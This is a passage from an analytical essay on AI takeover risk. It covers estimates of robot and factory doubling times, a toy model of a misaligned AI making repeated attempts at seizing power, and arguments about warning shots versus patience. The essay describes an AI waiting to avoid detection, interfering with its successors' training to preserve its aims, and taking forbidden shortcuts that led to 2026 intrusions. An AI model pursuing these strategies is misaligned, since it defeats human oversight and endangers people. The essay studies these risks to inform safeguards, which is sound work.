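The figure for workers is based partly on studies in which the very best produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and on the assumption that advice can close most of that gap. But a new roofer who hears through an earpiece where to put the next nail still lacks strong knees and twenty years of practice. The figure for companies has a similar weakness because the best companies may also have better machines, though Davidson and Hadshar make some allowance for this.

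Some readers think the estimate is too low. A comment on the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* relays David Manheim's objection that the calculation assumes worker quality is normally distributed, with nobody far above average. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, copying them would bring a larger gain, but only if an AI can explain to others what makes them better.

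Even a tenfold rise in output would not by itself give the AI power over the workers, because they would work for the company that used the AI, much as Luna's staff worked for Andon Labs. The AI's leverage would grow if managers forgot how to run the plant without it, or if workers came to follow its instructions out of habit.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar ask how long robots and factories would take to produce an equal number of new ones. They assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI able to control the machines, and they estimate the doubling time in two ways:

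- American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The paper prints billions, evidently by mistake.) Factories that made only more factories would take about two years to double at that rate, and better management might cut this to a year or less.
- A humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and might do work worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labor brings it back to about one.

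The paper gives an estimate of roughly a year in most places but "a few years" in another. The last doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years.

Binder (2026), of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar result in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using government tables that record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. He estimates that an economy that needed no human labor and reinvested everything it made could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Both estimates depend on how much American industry produces with its existing equipment, so their agreement provides less support than agreement between independent estimates would.

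Binder also models the years before full automation. If an AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived today, total output would take several years to double, because there are too few robots and too few machine tools to make more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Jobs that robots can't do would slow this growth less than one might expect. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This assumes that people can switch to that task. If it is repairing chip-making machines, most of them would need years of training.

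Binder argues that an AI that can do every remote job can operate machinery, and that decades of remote-controlled machines show the hardware is good enough. This argument does not answer Lee's objection that robots wear out and cost too much to repair.

The time needed to reach 100 million humanoid robots depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 by 2025, and a thousandfold increase would take about ten doublings. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five of these doublings, as robots become cheaper to make. If the growth rate doubles after every three, a rough calculation gives about 5.4 years to reach 100 million when the first doubling takes one year, and about 10.8 when it takes two. Lee's estimate for getting from a good prototype to 100 million or more robots was 10 to 20 years, so the two sides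 differ less about this stage than their overall forecasts suggest, and more about when the prototype will be good enough.

Davidson and Hadshar use fruit flies and rats to argue that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. They call this an upper bound on speed, but a LessWrong reader objects that evolution is not a perfect engineer, so superhuman designers might do better. A commenter in a related discussion, *What's this about hitting plateaus though?*, expects superintelligence to cut costs much faster than past industries did. If so, the later doublings would be quicker, but the first factories would still need land, electricity and permission.

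Binder expects at least one country to permit the building, because a country that accepts will soon be much richer and better armed than one that refuses. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in building faster. Workers and local residents in those states would probably also have fewer chances to object.

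The first robots would belong to companies and governments, so a misaligned AI would gain from them only if it controlled their software. Davidson and Hadshar write that, all else equal, a faster build-out would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover use new physical infrastructure.

### A simple model of repeated attempts

A system that can't take power in one attempt may be able to try many times. The following numbers are invented to show how this works.

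| Step | Chance of success, given success so far |
|---|---|
| Acquire a holding | 0.8 |
| Keep custody | 0.5 |
| Exchange it for goods or labor | 0.5 |
| Coordinate the labor | 0.4 |
| Survive countermeasures | 0.25 |

Multiplying these gives p = 0.02, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance d of preventing further attempts, perhaps because people find the system and delete every copy. Otherwise the system tries again under the same conditions.

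Let S be the chance that the system eventually succeeds. It succeeds at once with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails but can continue, and its chance is then S again. So

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

In the table, doubling the system's chance of surviving countermeasures raises p to 4 percent, and making the first three steps certain raises p to 10 percent.

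| Chance that a failure ends everything | p = 2% | p = 4% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| 10% | 17% | 29% | 53% |
| 1% | 67% | 81% | 92% |

If a system has a 2 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt (p) and a 10 percent chance of being stopped by people after each failure (d), it eventually succeeds about 17 percent of the time. If d is only 1 percent, it succeeds 67 percent of the time. With d at 10 percent, either doubling p or halving d raises the chance of eventual success to about 29 percent. What people learn from failures and do about them therefore matters as much as the system's skill.

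The table also shows the limits of digital skill. Even a system that never fails at the first three steps succeeds in only 10 percent of single attempts, because it still has to coordinate people and survive opposition. To get past 10 percent, it has to improve at those two steps or find a route that avoids them.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer a great deal.

Repeated attempts may all fail for the same reason. Suppose p is equally likely to be 4 percent or zero, where zero means that some obstacle always stops the system. The average is still 2 percent, but at d = 1 percent the chance of eventual success is only about 40 percent instead of 67 percent, because trying again does not help when p is zero.

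Sotala argues that alternative routes make the system more likely to succeed, and some of them skip steps. Carlsmith also warns that people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the total probability. Someone who divided the same process into three steps might estimate more than 2 percent.

Both sides may also learn from the system's failures, which the system may remember, raising p, and which banks and AI companies may investigate, raising d. In the model, the system tries again immediately, although a real one might prefer to wait.

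### Early failures, or patience

If AI systems tried as soon as they could, people would probably see failures before a success. In the model, a series averages about eight attempts when d is 10 percent and about 34 when it is 1 percent. So if people rarely respond to failures, they see many more warnings, but the system is also more likely to succeed eventually.

Carlsmith calls failures of this kind "warning shots" and thinks they could do a lot of good. In his simplest example, a laboratory notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. Worse incidents might lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. He points out that accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans.

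But he gives three reasons not to rely on warnings. First, noticing a problem does not solve it, and training a system not to lie may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect. Second, more capable systems are better at predicting which attempts will fail, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. Third, some companies will continue for money or advantage, as countries have continued to burn fossil fuels despite decades of warnings.

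Carlsmith adds that the period when AI systems make obvious attempts to gain power could be very short, because recognizing that power would be useful takes much the same understanding as recognizing that people would punish a clumsy attempt.

Karnofsky thinks a hostile AI's best strategy might be to "do absolutely nothing". He makes this case for patience in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025, after he had joined Anthropic. He argues that if the AI is helpful and honest, people will put it in charge of more and more and make it more capable. He considers a spectacular early attack one of its worst options, because it would alarm everyone without giving the AI control.

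Waiting is risky for the AI, however, because a newer model may replace it. Suppose a system can make only one attempt, which has a 2 percent chance of success now and would have a 10 percent chance in a year. Waiting is better if the system has more than a 20 percent chance of still being in use by then. GPT-4o lasted about 21 months in ChatGPT, despite its devoted users, so a model may not stay in use for several years. Frequent replacement could therefore make a misaligned system act earlier, when it is weaker and easier to stop.

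Karnofsky acknowledges this deadline and expects an AI to respond by quietly interfering with the training of its successors so that they share its aims. He considers this the opportunity people should watch most closely. The AI would have to solve part of a problem its developers have not solved, that of giving a new model a particular set of aims. If it did, its successors could keep waiting.

Nearly all systems also have to be patient. If 1,000 copies each had an independent 1 percent chance per year of acting too early, the chance that none did in a given year would be about 0.004 percent (0.99^1000). Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so the chance that they all wait may be higher. But different companies' models may not cooperate, and Karnofsky expects some systems to cause trouble even when it is foolish. On this argument, some early failures are likely even if most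 systems are patient.

The systems behind the 2026 intrusions seem to have been impatient, since they took forbidden shortcuts in ordinary tasks and tests. But the intrusions are poor evidence about patient systems, which would have left nothing to investigate.

People may also not recognize a failure when it happens. Karnofsky points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that many customers use AI under agreements requiring that every conversation be deleted. If a system caused serious harm under such an agreement, investigators might blame the customer and never learn that the AI had acted on its own. In the model, deleting the records lowers d. Karnofsky suggests compromises such as keeping records securely for a limited period.

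A patient strategy depends on people handing over physical capacity. Carlsmith expects them to be tempted because AI systems will be useful. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than people, which could design vaccines and win elections for anyone who gave them the right rewards. Even people who knew the risk would find it hard to refuse such help during a pandemic or a war.

Good behavior in a minor role is weak evidence about what a system would do with more power, since a trustworthy system and a patient hostile one would both behave well. So it is safer to hand over capacity in ways that people can reverse. Ukraine's power companies recovered quickly in 2015 because their staff could still run the substations by hand. A company that had replaced those workers with software would have had no one to operate the substations manually.
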